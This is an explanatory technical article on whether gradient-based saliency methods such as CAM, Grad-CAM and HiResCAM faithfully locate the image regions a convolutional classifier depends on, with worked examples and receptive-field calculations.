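# Are gradient-based saliency maps valid when a network's units do not correspond to places in its input?

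## What does a saliency map claim, and when is the claim valid?

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to a given output. For image classifiers, the map is usually a heatmap over the photograph, with warm colours on the dog when the network's answer is "dog". People mostly use these maps to check whether a network reaches right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Grad-CAM*, the paper behind one of the most popular methods, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses and found that the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

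Grad-CAM computes its heatmap on a hidden layer deep inside the network, not on the photograph itself. It then stretches the heatmap over the photograph as if each position in the hidden layer corresponded to the part of the picture beneath it. This assumption is roughly true in some networks and doubtful in others, and some hidden layers have no positions to match to the photograph.

### A small classifier

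Our example is a classifier that receives colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and returns two scores, one for "dog" and one for "cat". The photograph we give it has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. Each pixel has three input channels: red, green and blue. An input channel is one measured variable of the input, such as one electrode's signal in a brain recording or one spectral band in a satellite image.

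The network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, using weights set by training. A unit is one slot in a layer, and its activation is the number in that slot for a given photograph. The early layers are convolutional, so each one slides small sets of weights across the whole picture and records the response at each position. The grid of responses from one set of weights is called a feature channel. The grids shrink from layer to layer, and the last convolutional layer has 64 feature channels of 14 × 14 positions (the 14 × 14 is the real figure for VGG, a classic image classifier; the 64 is for convenience). If we stretch the grid over the photograph, each position covers 16 × 16 pixels. A fully connected layer follows, in which each unit draws on all 196 positions, and the network then outputs the two scores.

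Other networks first compress the input into a short learned code of perhaps 32 numbers. Each number is a latent variable that may combine many input positions or channels.

The last step, the softmax, turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods usually use the score before the softmax. The probability of "dog" also goes up when the cat score goes down, so a map of the probability would mix evidence for a dog with evidence against a cat.

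That leaves the gradient. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain it with one pixel: raise its red value from 232 to 233, leave everything else alone, and suppose that the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score $y$, divided by the change in the input value $x_i$, approximates a derivative:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{y(x+\delta e_i)-y(x)}{\delta}$$

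Here $\delta$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ picks out the one value that changes. The gradient is the list of all such derivatives, 150,528 of them for this classifier, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all.

### Two families of maps

An input-gradient method differentiates the score through every layer, down to the pixels. The original 2013 version keeps the largest absolute derivative among the three colours at each pixel, while SmoothGrad, a later method, adds the three up, as Mucsányi and colleagues record. Either way, the map has the same coordinates as the photograph because each derivative belongs to a pixel. The arrangement of the hidden units doesn't affect the map, so shuffling all the units in a layer and rewiring the weights to match would leave it unchanged.

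An activation-map method such as Grad-CAM stops at a hidden layer. Grad-CAM weights each feature channel by its average gradient and adds the channels up to give one score for each of the 196 grid positions. People accept such a coarse map because pixel-level maps are hard to read. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes pixel-level maps as noisy and says the hidden feature maps contain more class-specific information. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested a picture of one cat and one dog, the pixel-level maps for the two animals were nearly identical, but Grad-CAM's map for "cat" covered only the cat.

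An activation-map method still has to convert the 196 scores on the hidden grid into a map of the photograph. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, the same smoothing used to enlarge a small picture. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that this fails to connect the meaning of a grid cell with the meaning of a pixel, and proposes letting every cell contribute to every pixel, with a weight that decreases with distance. Mucsányi and colleagues say that the enlargement has no theoretical justification, but that the maps do fairly well in tests on convolutional networks.

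A line of calculus shows what the rule replaces. Write $h_p$ for the activations at grid position $p$, all 64 feature channels together, and $x_q$ for the pixels in square $q$ of the photograph. Everything passes through the hidden layer, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_q}=\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_p}\,\frac{\partial h_p}{\partial x_q}$$

An input-gradient method computes the whole sum. An activation-map method builds a score for each $p$ out of the activations and the first factor, and puts the stretching rule where the second factor stood. In effect it assumes that $h_p$ responds to the square under $p$ and to little else. With a layer of 32 latent variables there is no $p$ at all, and an activation-map method has nothing to draw until somebody supplies a rule. The input-gradient map still exists. (Whether it means anything is a separate matter.)

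### Four claims in one heatmap

Someone who looks at a heatmap with a warm patch on the dog's head can take at least four claims from it:

1. Uniqueness: the stated method fixes the map, so that anyone who applies it to the same network and photograph gets the same heatmap.
2. Place: the marked place is the place that the hidden unit represents.
3. Dependence: the network's output depends on the marked place.
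4. Origin: the signal in the data originates there.

Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

Uniqueness can fail while the other conditions hold. Suppose a paper reports only "Grad-CAM", and two readers pick different layers. One gets heat on the dog's head and the other on its back. The units there represent those places, and both places raise the score and show dog. This happens often. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible maps for the same photograph and class in one standard vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and carries a vector for each patch, the patch token, through its layers. For a picture of a terrier, some of their maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted.

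Convolutional networks leave less room for two networks with identical outputs to have quite different heatmaps, but it can still happen. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) identifies one cause in the normalisation used by class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM's predecessor. Suppose that two positions have dog scores of 4 and 1. Dividing by the maximum turns these into 1 and 0.25. Adding 10 to the score of every class at every position doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but the normalised scores become 1 and 0.79. Rescaling from the minimum to the maximum fixes this, but it gives the lowest position a zero whatever that position contributed.

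A layer that mirrors its grid from left to right would complicate the place claim. In a photograph with a dog at each edge, the heat produced by the right-hand dog would land on the left-hand dog, which is a real dog and also raises the score. This example is contrived, but ordinary training does not directly penalise a network for keeping information about one place in another place's slot. Mucsányi and colleagues contrast segmentation networks, which learn from a label for every pixel, with classifiers, whose training supervises only the total over all positions.

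Faithfulness refers to the dependence claim, that a map agrees with what the network's output depends on. This claim alone fails when units along the bottom edge respond to a second dog there but the next layer gives those units a weight of zero, so erasing that dog would not change the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built such a network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They took a VGG-style classifier, cut the connections from the lowest 9 of the 14 grid rows, and trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It reached 66.5% accuracy, against 71.5% without the cut. The lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect its output. The researchers then made 200 test pictures, half by pasting and half with an image generator, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in this strip. Grad-CAM still marked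 the strip, where the norm of the map was about 22% of the norm of the whole map. This happens because Grad-CAM applies one weight to a whole feature channel, so a channel weighted highly for what it detects at the top of the picture has the same weight at the bottom.

The network was rigged, and nobody deploys a classifier with two thirds of a layer disconnected. The evidence from ordinary networks is milder but not reassuring. Selvaraju and colleagues compared saliency maps with occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method, and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is better but still weak by ordinary standards.

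Claims about dependence are easier to justify for input-gradient maps, but only within limits. The derivative measures how the network's output responds to infinitesimal changes in one pixel at a time, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn against treating it as a list of the causes of a prediction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* moves toward that reading when it describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at".

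Only the origin claim fails in an example from *Feature salience* (2026), where the same watermark appears on dog and cat pictures and covers part of the dog. An optimal classifier uses the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the fur. The score therefore depends on the watermark, so a map that highlights it is faithful, even though the watermark contains no information about whether the animal is a dog. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular attribution methods consistently give importance to suppressors. The weights that extract a signal (a filter) need not resemble the way the signal appears in the data (its pattern). Whether highlighting a suppressor counts as an error depends on what the map's user wants to know. Highlighting the watermark would help an engineer debug the classifier but would mislead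 a biologist who hopes to learn what distinguishes the two species.

Readers often go beyond all four. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of saliency maps for networks that learn to play video games, found that researchers used the maps to attribute concepts and intentions to the networks. One interpretation was that the network noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute this.

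### Three senses of spatial correspondence

The word "represents" in the place claim needs a more precise definition. Let $R(p)$ be the square of pixels under grid position $p$ after the stretching. Hidden units have spatial correspondence if each unit's index identifies the input region that the unit mainly depends on, so the units at $p$ depend mainly on $R(p)$. In practice, people use "spatial correspondence" in three senses.

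In the index sense, slot $p$ merely has the same number as an input position, because the program filled the hidden array in the order of the image. One can verify this by reading the code.

The information sense concerns where the content of $h_p$ comes from. It holds if $h_p$ contains more information about $R(p)$ than about any other square of the same size. That is, $I(h_p;x_{R(p)})>I(h_p;x_{R(q)})$ for every $q\neq p$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that can be learned about one quantity from another.

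In the influence sense, an intervention on the pixels in $R(p)$ changes $h_p$ more than an equally large intervention anywhere else does. For very small interventions, this means the derivative $\partial h_p/\partial x_{R(q)}$ has its largest norm at $q=p$.

One of these senses can hold when another fails. If a layer replaces the activations at every position with their average over all 196 positions, each slot keeps its number, so the index sense still holds. The other two senses fail because all the slots now hold identical content. Similarly, if a unit that detects ears is already at its maximum activation, we can tell from that activation that there is an ear in $R(p)$, but a slight change to the ear's pixels doesn't affect it.

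This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in the recent literature. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) states that the patch tokens of a vision transformer preserve spatial correspondence to image regions. Wall and colleagues say that arranging the tokens in a grid is only for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space internally. The first statement is correct in the index sense. It does not conflict with the second, which concerns what the tokens contain after the layers have mixed them.

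An activation-map method can produce a picture when units correspond to places only in the index sense. The picture supports the dependence claim only if the units also correspond to places in the influence sense, because nothing weaker justifies replacing the chain rule's second factor with a stretching rule. The scores must also reflect how the later layers use each position, and Grad-CAM's scores did not do this in the masked network.

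That network also shows the gap between the index and influence senses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected 9 of 14 grid rows, or 64% of the grid, but only 24% of the image could no longer affect the output. The five remaining rows draw on pixels far below their own squares, because a unit's receptive field, the set of input positions that can affect it, is much larger than its square. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradient and activation position by position, put no heat on that 24% of the image. But its map was blank over 61% of the image, including a broad band across the middle whose pixels could still change the answer.

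## How is Grad-CAM computed in a convolutional network?

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced CAM, the method Grad-CAM is based on, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works on image classifiers whose final layers are unusually simple. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each feature channel to its average over all positions. A linear classifier then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages, with separate weights for each class.

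### Class activation mapping

Write $h_{k,p}$ for the activation of feature channel $k$ at position $p$, $w_k$ for the weight of that channel in the dog score, and $Z$ for the number of positions, which is 196 on our grid. The dog score is then

$$y=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p h_{k,p}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p M_p,\qquad M_p=\sum_k w_k\,h_{k,p}$$

Both expressions for $y$ add the same products in a different order. The first averages over positions before applying the weights, so it does not give a separate contribution for each position. The second adds up the weighted feature channels at each position to get that position's contribution, $M_p$, then averages over positions. The 196 values of $M_p$ are the class activation map.

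Suppose that the grid has just two positions, with the cat on the left and the dog on the right, and that the layer has two feature channels. One responds to floppy ears, with activations (0, 4) and a weight of 3 in the dog score. The other responds to whiskers, with activations (2, 0) and a weight of −1. Their averages are 2 and 1, so the dog score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If we go position by position instead, the left contributes −2 and the right contributes 12, and the average is again 5. The map is a rearrangement of the sum that the network computes anyway. (A classifier may also add a constant, the bias, to each score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little difference to accuracy.)

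Few classifiers at the time ended this way. To get a CAM map out of VGG, Zhou and colleagues removed its fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 feature channels, and retrained the network on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. Its top-1 error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The resulting map explains the altered network rather than the original.

### The five steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps for networks as they stood. In a network with several fully connected layers, no single weight links a feature channel to a class, so they use a gradient in its place:

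1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activations $h_{k,p}$ at a chosen layer.
2. Take one class's score $y$, before the softmax, and differentiate it back to that layer. Our layer of 64 feature channels and 196 positions gives 12,544 derivatives.
3. Average the derivatives of each feature channel over all positions to get the channel's weight: $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \partial y/\partial h_{k,p}$.
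4. Add up the feature channels with these weights and set negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU: $L_p=\max\left(0,\sum_k \alpha_k h_{k,p}\right)$.
5. Enlarge the 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224 pixels and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.

Grad-CAM can be applied to any layer. Selvaraju and colleagues choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to be the best compromise between spatial information and meaningful features. They write that "convolutional features naturally retain spatial information which is lost in fully-connected layers", and that the deepest layers respond to the most meaningful things, such as parts of objects. When they tried earlier layers of VGG on a picture of a cat, the maps located the cat progressively worse, which they attribute to the smaller receptive fields in those layers. This result supports choosing a deep layer over a shallow one,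 but it doesn't measure how much spatial information the deep layer has kept.

The averaging in step 3 is less well justified. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k$ as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network. It treats the later layers as though they responded to each feature channel in a fixed proportion that is the same at every position. This is true of a network with pooling, but it may not be true of our classifier, whose fully connected layer has separate weights for each position.

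The ReLU keeps only the places that count in favour of the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%, because negative regions often belong to other objects in the picture. They also reverse the sign of the gradients to show the places whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, this map for "dog" would mark the cat.

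Rescaling makes the map readable but discards its magnitude, because the highest value always becomes 1, however small it was before. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that VGG assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to an airliner and about 10⁻¹⁶ to the cat. Grad-CAM's maps for the two animals still located them correctly. The researchers count this as robustness, but it also means that a map's brightness does not show how much probability the network assigns to the class.

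### Why Grad-CAM reduces to CAM

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier, the gradient is easy to work out. Raising $h_{k,p}$ by a small amount raises the average of feature channel $k$ by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the classifier multiplies this by $w_k$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{k,p}}=\frac{w_k}{Z}\quad\text{for every } p$$

The derivative is the same at all positions, so averaging it changes nothing and $\alpha_k=w_k/Z$. The weighted sum in step 4 becomes

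$$\sum_k \alpha_k h_{k,p}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k h_{k,p}=\frac{M_p}{Z}$$

This is the CAM map times one over the number of positions, a constant that disappears when we rescale the map. In the two-position example, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2 and the map before the ReLU is (−1, 6), half of CAM's (−2, 12). The ReLU is the only difference left, and even that goes if the CAM map is drawn with its negative values cut off, as is common. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooled value as a sum instead of an average, in which case $\alpha_k=w_k$ exactly.)

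Several standard classifier families, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, end this way, so CAM's full justification applies to Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer. The full justification does not apply to the original VGG or to any earlier layer of a ResNet.

### Finding the object is a different task

The early papers tested their maps by localisation. ImageNet's localisation contest asks for a class and a box around the object, and an answer is wrong if either one is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On VGG-16, the 16-layer version of VGG, they reported these errors, in percent:

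| Method | Localisation error, first answer | Localisation error, five answers | Classification error, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM (altered network) | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Input gradients | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |

These figures are dated, but people still cite them as evidence for Grad-CAM. Both activation-map methods clearly beat the input gradients. Grad-CAM has a small lead over CAM on the first answer because CAM's altered network gets the class wrong more often. Among the pictures that each network classified correctly, the table implies that Grad-CAM's box was wrong for 37.5% and CAM's for 35.7%.

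None of this measures faithfulness. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give the example of a network that recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful map would mark the tracks, so a box drawn around the marked region would miss the train and the map would get a low localisation score. A milder version of this problem can occur even with a network that classifies well. If it recognises dogs by their heads, a faithful map yields a box that is too small.

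Selvaraju and colleagues' own comparisons show that a map can localise objects better while explaining the classification less well. Taking the absolute value of every derivative lowered the localisation error from 59.65% to 58.19%, although it erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. As they point out, most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so losing this difference has little effect on the localisation error. Cai (2025) argues in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that many later CAM methods are still based on a confusion between the ability to localise and the ability to explain.

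### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin trace Grad-CAM's unfaithfulness to the averaging in step 3. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips it and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

$$H_p=\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{k,p}}\,h_{k,p}$$

A feature channel with two positions might have activations (1, 1) and gradients (2, 0). The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM's map is (1, 1), while HiResCAM's is (2, 0). If the score is $2h_1+0h_2$, the second position contributes nothing, but Grad-CAM gives it as much heat as the first. With activations of (1, 3) and the same gradients, Grad-CAM's map would be (1, 3), which is highest at the position that has no effect on the score.

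Draelos and Carin prove their guarantee for convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, with the map taken at the last convolutional layer. The proof is short. Such a network has a separate weight $w_{k,p}$ for each feature channel at each position, and its score is

$$y=b+\sum_p\sum_k w_{k,p}\,h_{k,p}$$

where $b$ is the bias. The gradient is $w_{k,p}$, so $H_p$ is exactly what position $p$ adds to the score, and the whole map sums to $y-b$. Grad-CAM replaces $w_{k,p}$ by its average over all positions and so applies weights learned for one place to another. This is how it came to mark animals in a strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network could not use. The guarantee also covers networks with global average pooling, a special case in which $w_{k,p}$ is the same everywhere and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all agree.

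To compare the methods where they differ, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling and trained them on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was zero for all 20 classes, while Grad-CAM's was never zero. HiResCAM's result follows from their proof that its map gives those locations exactly, so it is not independent evidence. Grad-CAM's maps were less faithful but looked more convincing. They matched the outlines of the objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet version, and crowd workers who saw the maps in pairs judged them bigger and more focused on the object for most classes. They also report that in chest scans where the network had found lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart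 and the body wall.

Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either method on any other convolutional network, including those with two or more fully connected layers. VGG, the network used for Grad-CAM's localisation figures, is one of these. For example, suppose the score is $y=1-\max(0,\,1-h_1-h_2)$, which takes one hidden ReLU unit, and the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ at two positions are both 1. The score is 1. It stays at 1 if we set either activation to zero, but drops to 0 if we set both to zero, so it depends on at least one of the positions being active. Yet both gradients are zero when both activations are 1, so the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are blank.

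Cai interprets HiResCAM in such cases using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. The players are the grid positions, and a position that has not joined has its activations set to zero. If we replace the later layers by their linear approximation at the photograph, each position adds the same amount, $H_p$, regardless of which positions joined before it. HiResCAM therefore gives the exact Shapley values for the linear approximation, but its accuracy for the network itself depends on how good that approximation is. In the example above, the true Shapley values are ½ and ½.

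Much of the later work adjusts the weights in other ways. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) says Grad-CAM's averaging produces coarse maps that miss small or faint features, and lists successors that add higher derivatives or smooth out noise. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes these methods as attempts to keep Grad-CAM's speed while improving its resolution, stability or theory. The gains have been slight on networks with pooling. Cai ran a ResNet on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and measured how far its confidence fell when it was given only the parts the map highlighted. The average drop was 13.84% for Grad-CAM and 14.27% for Grad-CAM++, a well-known successor. Random weights gave a drop of 67.35%, so the weights matter, but choosing among sensible ones made little difference.

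### Adding the same amount to every class score

All these maps explain a score before the softmax, but different sets of scores can give the same probabilities. As in the earlier example, adding a constant to every class's score at every position changes the CAM map but not the probabilities. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* objects that this violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks which compute the same function should get the same map. Adding the constant as a bias after the pooling would not change the map, but Zhou and colleagues' networks have no such bias.

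Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a stronger version of the argument, in which they add an arbitrary function of the input to all the scores. The probabilities again stay the same, but the gradients of the scores can become anything, so rescaling from minimum to maximum, which only removes a constant, does not help. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make the same point about gradients at hidden units, so it also applies to Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. If we add $5h_2$ to both the dog score and the cat score in the example with activations (1, 1) and gradients (2, 0), the HiResCAM map for "dog" changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), while the probabilities stay the same. HiResCAM's guarantee still holds, because the new map is faithful to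 the new score. But a user who wants to know why the network answered "dog" and not "cat" now has a map dominated by a position that does not affect the choice.

The obvious repair is to explain the probability. For two classes, Cai's formula for the resulting map, before the ReLU, is

$$E_{\text{dog}}^{\text{prob}}=p_{\text{dog}}\,p_{\text{cat}}\,\left(E_{\text{dog}}-E_{\text{cat}}\right)$$

where the $E$ on the right are the maps of the two scores. Whatever both scores share cancels in the subtraction. Cai shows a picture of a cat and a boxer dog in which Grad-CAM's map of the cat score also marked the boxer, while the map of the cat probability did not. Besides mixing evidence for one animal with evidence against the other, such a map fades as the network becomes certain, because the factor in front shrinks towards zero. When a ResNet gave an axolotl a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, the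 map of the probability failed to mark the animal. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities in general but make an exception for Grad-CAM because of this problem.

It is less clear how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that ordinary training produces gradients with so much recognisable structure, although classification does not require it. They conjecture that the scores also come to reflect how likely a given picture is among pictures of each class, which would make the maps informative, but partly about something other than the decision.

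All the formulas so far relate the score to the hidden grid, and HiResCAM's proof also covers only the 196 grid positions, not the pixels. Draelos and Carin justify enlarging the map to the size of the photograph by assuming that "typical CNNs preserve spatial relationships", and Cai similarly assumes that each feature channel is a shrunken version of the photograph with its layout intact.

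## Does a position in a convolutional feature map stand for the same place in the image?

A position in a convolutional feature map corresponds only roughly to a place in the image. Each unit in the last convolutional layer can respond only to a window of pixels around its position, so heat at the far right of the heatmap cannot come from the far left of the photograph. But in VGG, that window has about 150 times the area of the square that the heatmap assigns to the unit. Neither the network's design nor its training ensures that this square is the part of the window that affects the unit most.

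### What convolution guarantees

A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small window of the layer below, usually 3 × 3 positions:

$$h_{k,p}=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{d} w_{k,c,d}\;a_{c,p+d}\Big)$$

Here $a_{c,p+d}$ is an activation of feature channel $c$ in the layer below, $d$ runs over the nine offsets from the centre of the window to its cells, $b_k$ is a bias, and the weights $w$ form the kernel. The position $p$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the value the layer stores at $p$ comes from $p$ and its immediate neighbours in the layer below. The argument for spatial correspondence is based on this.

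The weights don't depend on $p$, so the layer applies the same kernel everywhere. This makes it translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the input by one position shifts the output by one position. Pooling layers weaken this property. Each of VGG's pooling layers keeps only the largest activation in every 2 × 2 block, which halves the grid. After four of them, the map has a stride of 16 pixels, so it moves by exactly one position when the photograph moves by 16 pixels, and smaller shifts don't correspond to any exact movement of the map. Small shifts can also change the network's final answer. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) shifted ImageNet pictures at random by up to 8 pixels and found that a ResNet-18 gave the same answer only 89.5% of the time.

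A convolutional layer can be equivariant and still shift its activations relative to the image. For example, if a kernel's only non-zero weight is the one for the right-hand neighbour, the layer copies every activation one position to the left. If all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 did this, the displacements would add up to 90 pixels, or between five and six positions on the 14 × 14 grid, and in our photograph the heat produced by the dog would appear over the cat. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such consistent shifts, but the architecture allows them. Equivariance does guarantee that any such displacement is the same across the whole picture, at least away from the edges.

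### How wide is the receptive field?

The receptive field grows from layer to layer, and two numbers are enough to keep track of it. Let $r_\ell$ be the width in pixels of the field of a unit in layer $\ell$, and $j_\ell$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring units. For a layer with a window of $k_\ell$ positions and a stride of $s_\ell$,

$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,j_{\ell-1},\qquad j_\ell=j_{\ell-1}\,s_\ell$$

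and both start at 1 for the pixels themselves. The first formula says that a window of $k$ units, spaced $j$ pixels apart, reaches $(k-1)j$ pixels further than a single unit does. VGG-16 uses 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 1 and 2 × 2 pooling with a stride of 2, which gives these widths in pixels:

| Stage of VGG-16 | Field after the convolutions | Field after pooling | Spacing after pooling |
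|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two convolutions) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 (two convolutions) | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 (three convolutions) | 40 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 (three convolutions) | 92 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 (three convolutions) | 196 | (map taken before pooling) | 16 |

The last three convolutions add 96 of the 196 pixels in the receptive field's width, because neighboring positions in their inputs are 16 pixels apart in the photograph. A unit in the middle of the grid receives input from about 77% of the photograph, but the heatmap shows its score on a square covering 0.5%.

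Near the edges, the field runs past the border of the photograph, where the network pads each layer with zeros. In VGG-16, only the four positions in the middle of the grid have fields that lie wholly inside a 224 × 224-pixel photograph. The fields of the other 192 include some padding, so equivariance is only approximate for almost the whole grid.

The term "receptive field" is used inconsistently in the literature. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, a 2017 guide to the calculations, uses it for the window in the layer directly below a unit, and "effective receptive field" for the whole area of the image that can affect the unit. Most other work, including the study described next, calls that whole area the receptive field and reserves "effective" for the part that noticeably influences the unit.

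### Where in the field does the influence lie?

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels in a unit's receptive field do not count equally. If they did, a field of 196 pixels would make heatmaps nearly worthless. Central pixels count more because they have more paths by which to affect the unit. For example, in a one-dimensional network of four layers where each unit adds up two neighbouring units below it, a unit at the top has a field of five pixels, and the numbers of paths from these pixels to the unit are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

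With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to that number, so the influential part takes up a smaller share of the field as the network gets deeper. Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights and, with some further assumptions, to networks with ReLU. In simulated networks, the width of the influential part grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

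Luo and colleagues then measured two trained networks by sending a gradient of 1 back from the central unit of the top layer to the input. One was a ResNet for labelling the parts of street scenes, with a stride of 16 and a full receptive field of 505 pixels. The region that influenced the unit was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, far smaller than the full field but still about nine times as wide as the unit's 16-pixel cell. They reasonably take their results as a sign that a lot of local information survives many layers of convolution. But training also widened the region by half, which makes it less accurate for a heatmap to treat the unit as standing for its own cell.

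Their formula gives a rough idea of what this means for VGG-16. If all the weights in a kernel are equal, a layer with a window of $k$ adds $(k^2-1)/12$ to the variance of the bell, in units of its own spacing. Adding up all the layers, and treating pooling as if it were averaging, we get

$$\sigma^2=\sum_\ell \frac{k_\ell^2-1}{12}\;j_{\ell-1}^2\approx 700,\qquad \sigma\approx 26\text{ pixels}$$

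In this idealised network, the square under a unit, which is the one the heatmap marks, supplies about 5% of the total influence on that unit. No other square of the same size supplies more, so spatial correspondence holds in the influence sense, but only narrowly, because each of the four adjoining squares supplies more than 80% as much. The figures for a real VGG will differ because its weights are unequal and of both signs. Still, the calculation suggests why a heatmap can be right about the side of the picture but wrong about a detail as small as an ear.

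Luo and colleagues examined only the central unit, and their theory describes averages over many inputs, so we can't tell from their work whether a given unit's field on a given photograph lies over the unit's own square. Zhang and Günther (2026) examined this directly in *FAME*. They picked one position in the last feature map and changed the photograph in 500 small steps to push all the activations at that position toward zero. The pixels that changed most are the ones the position depended on.

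In a ResNet101 given a picture of a bear, some positions in the feature map depended on a compact part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. Depth also mattered in a comparison of three face-recognition networks. In the shallowest, each position in the top row of the feature map depended on a fairly fixed area nearby. In the two deeper networks, these areas were larger and had shifted, so positions in the top row depended on the middle of the face. An enlarged heatmap would show this evidence on the forehead or the hair instead.

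Zhang and Günther conclude that the assumption behind activation-map methods fails in deeper networks. Their evidence is too limited to support this, since they show only one picture of a bear and one of a face in profile, and do not measure how far the fields move across a set of pictures. Their procedure also finds only one way of silencing a position, and they blur the result before showing it, which makes every field look wider. Still, Luo and colleagues' measurement at the centre could not have detected displaced fields, and the deeper networks are closer to what people use today.

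A removal test in the same paper gives some idea of how much this matters in practice. Zhang and Günther removed the pixels that each method ranked highest in 5,000 ImageNet pictures and scored how fast the classifier's performance fell, with higher scores being better. For the top 10% of pixels, their own pixel-level method scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM scored 0.27. For the top 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 to 2.17. These results fit the idea that enlarged maps find the right region but misplace the detail within it, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

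### Information about place without a place in the grid

A convolutional network can also record where something is by using one feature channel for dogs on the left and another for dogs on the right. We can then tell the position from which channel is active, even if we average each channel over the whole grid.

Islam and colleagues tested whether a network can still identify an object's location after global average pooling. They placed a small picture in one cell of a black canvas, divided into 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 cells, and trained a ResNet-18 with this pooling to name the cell. It was right every time. In a second version, they randomly shuffled the order of the channels after the pooling, and accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% on the three canvases. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to recognise the object, from 82.1% to 69.9% on the largest canvas.

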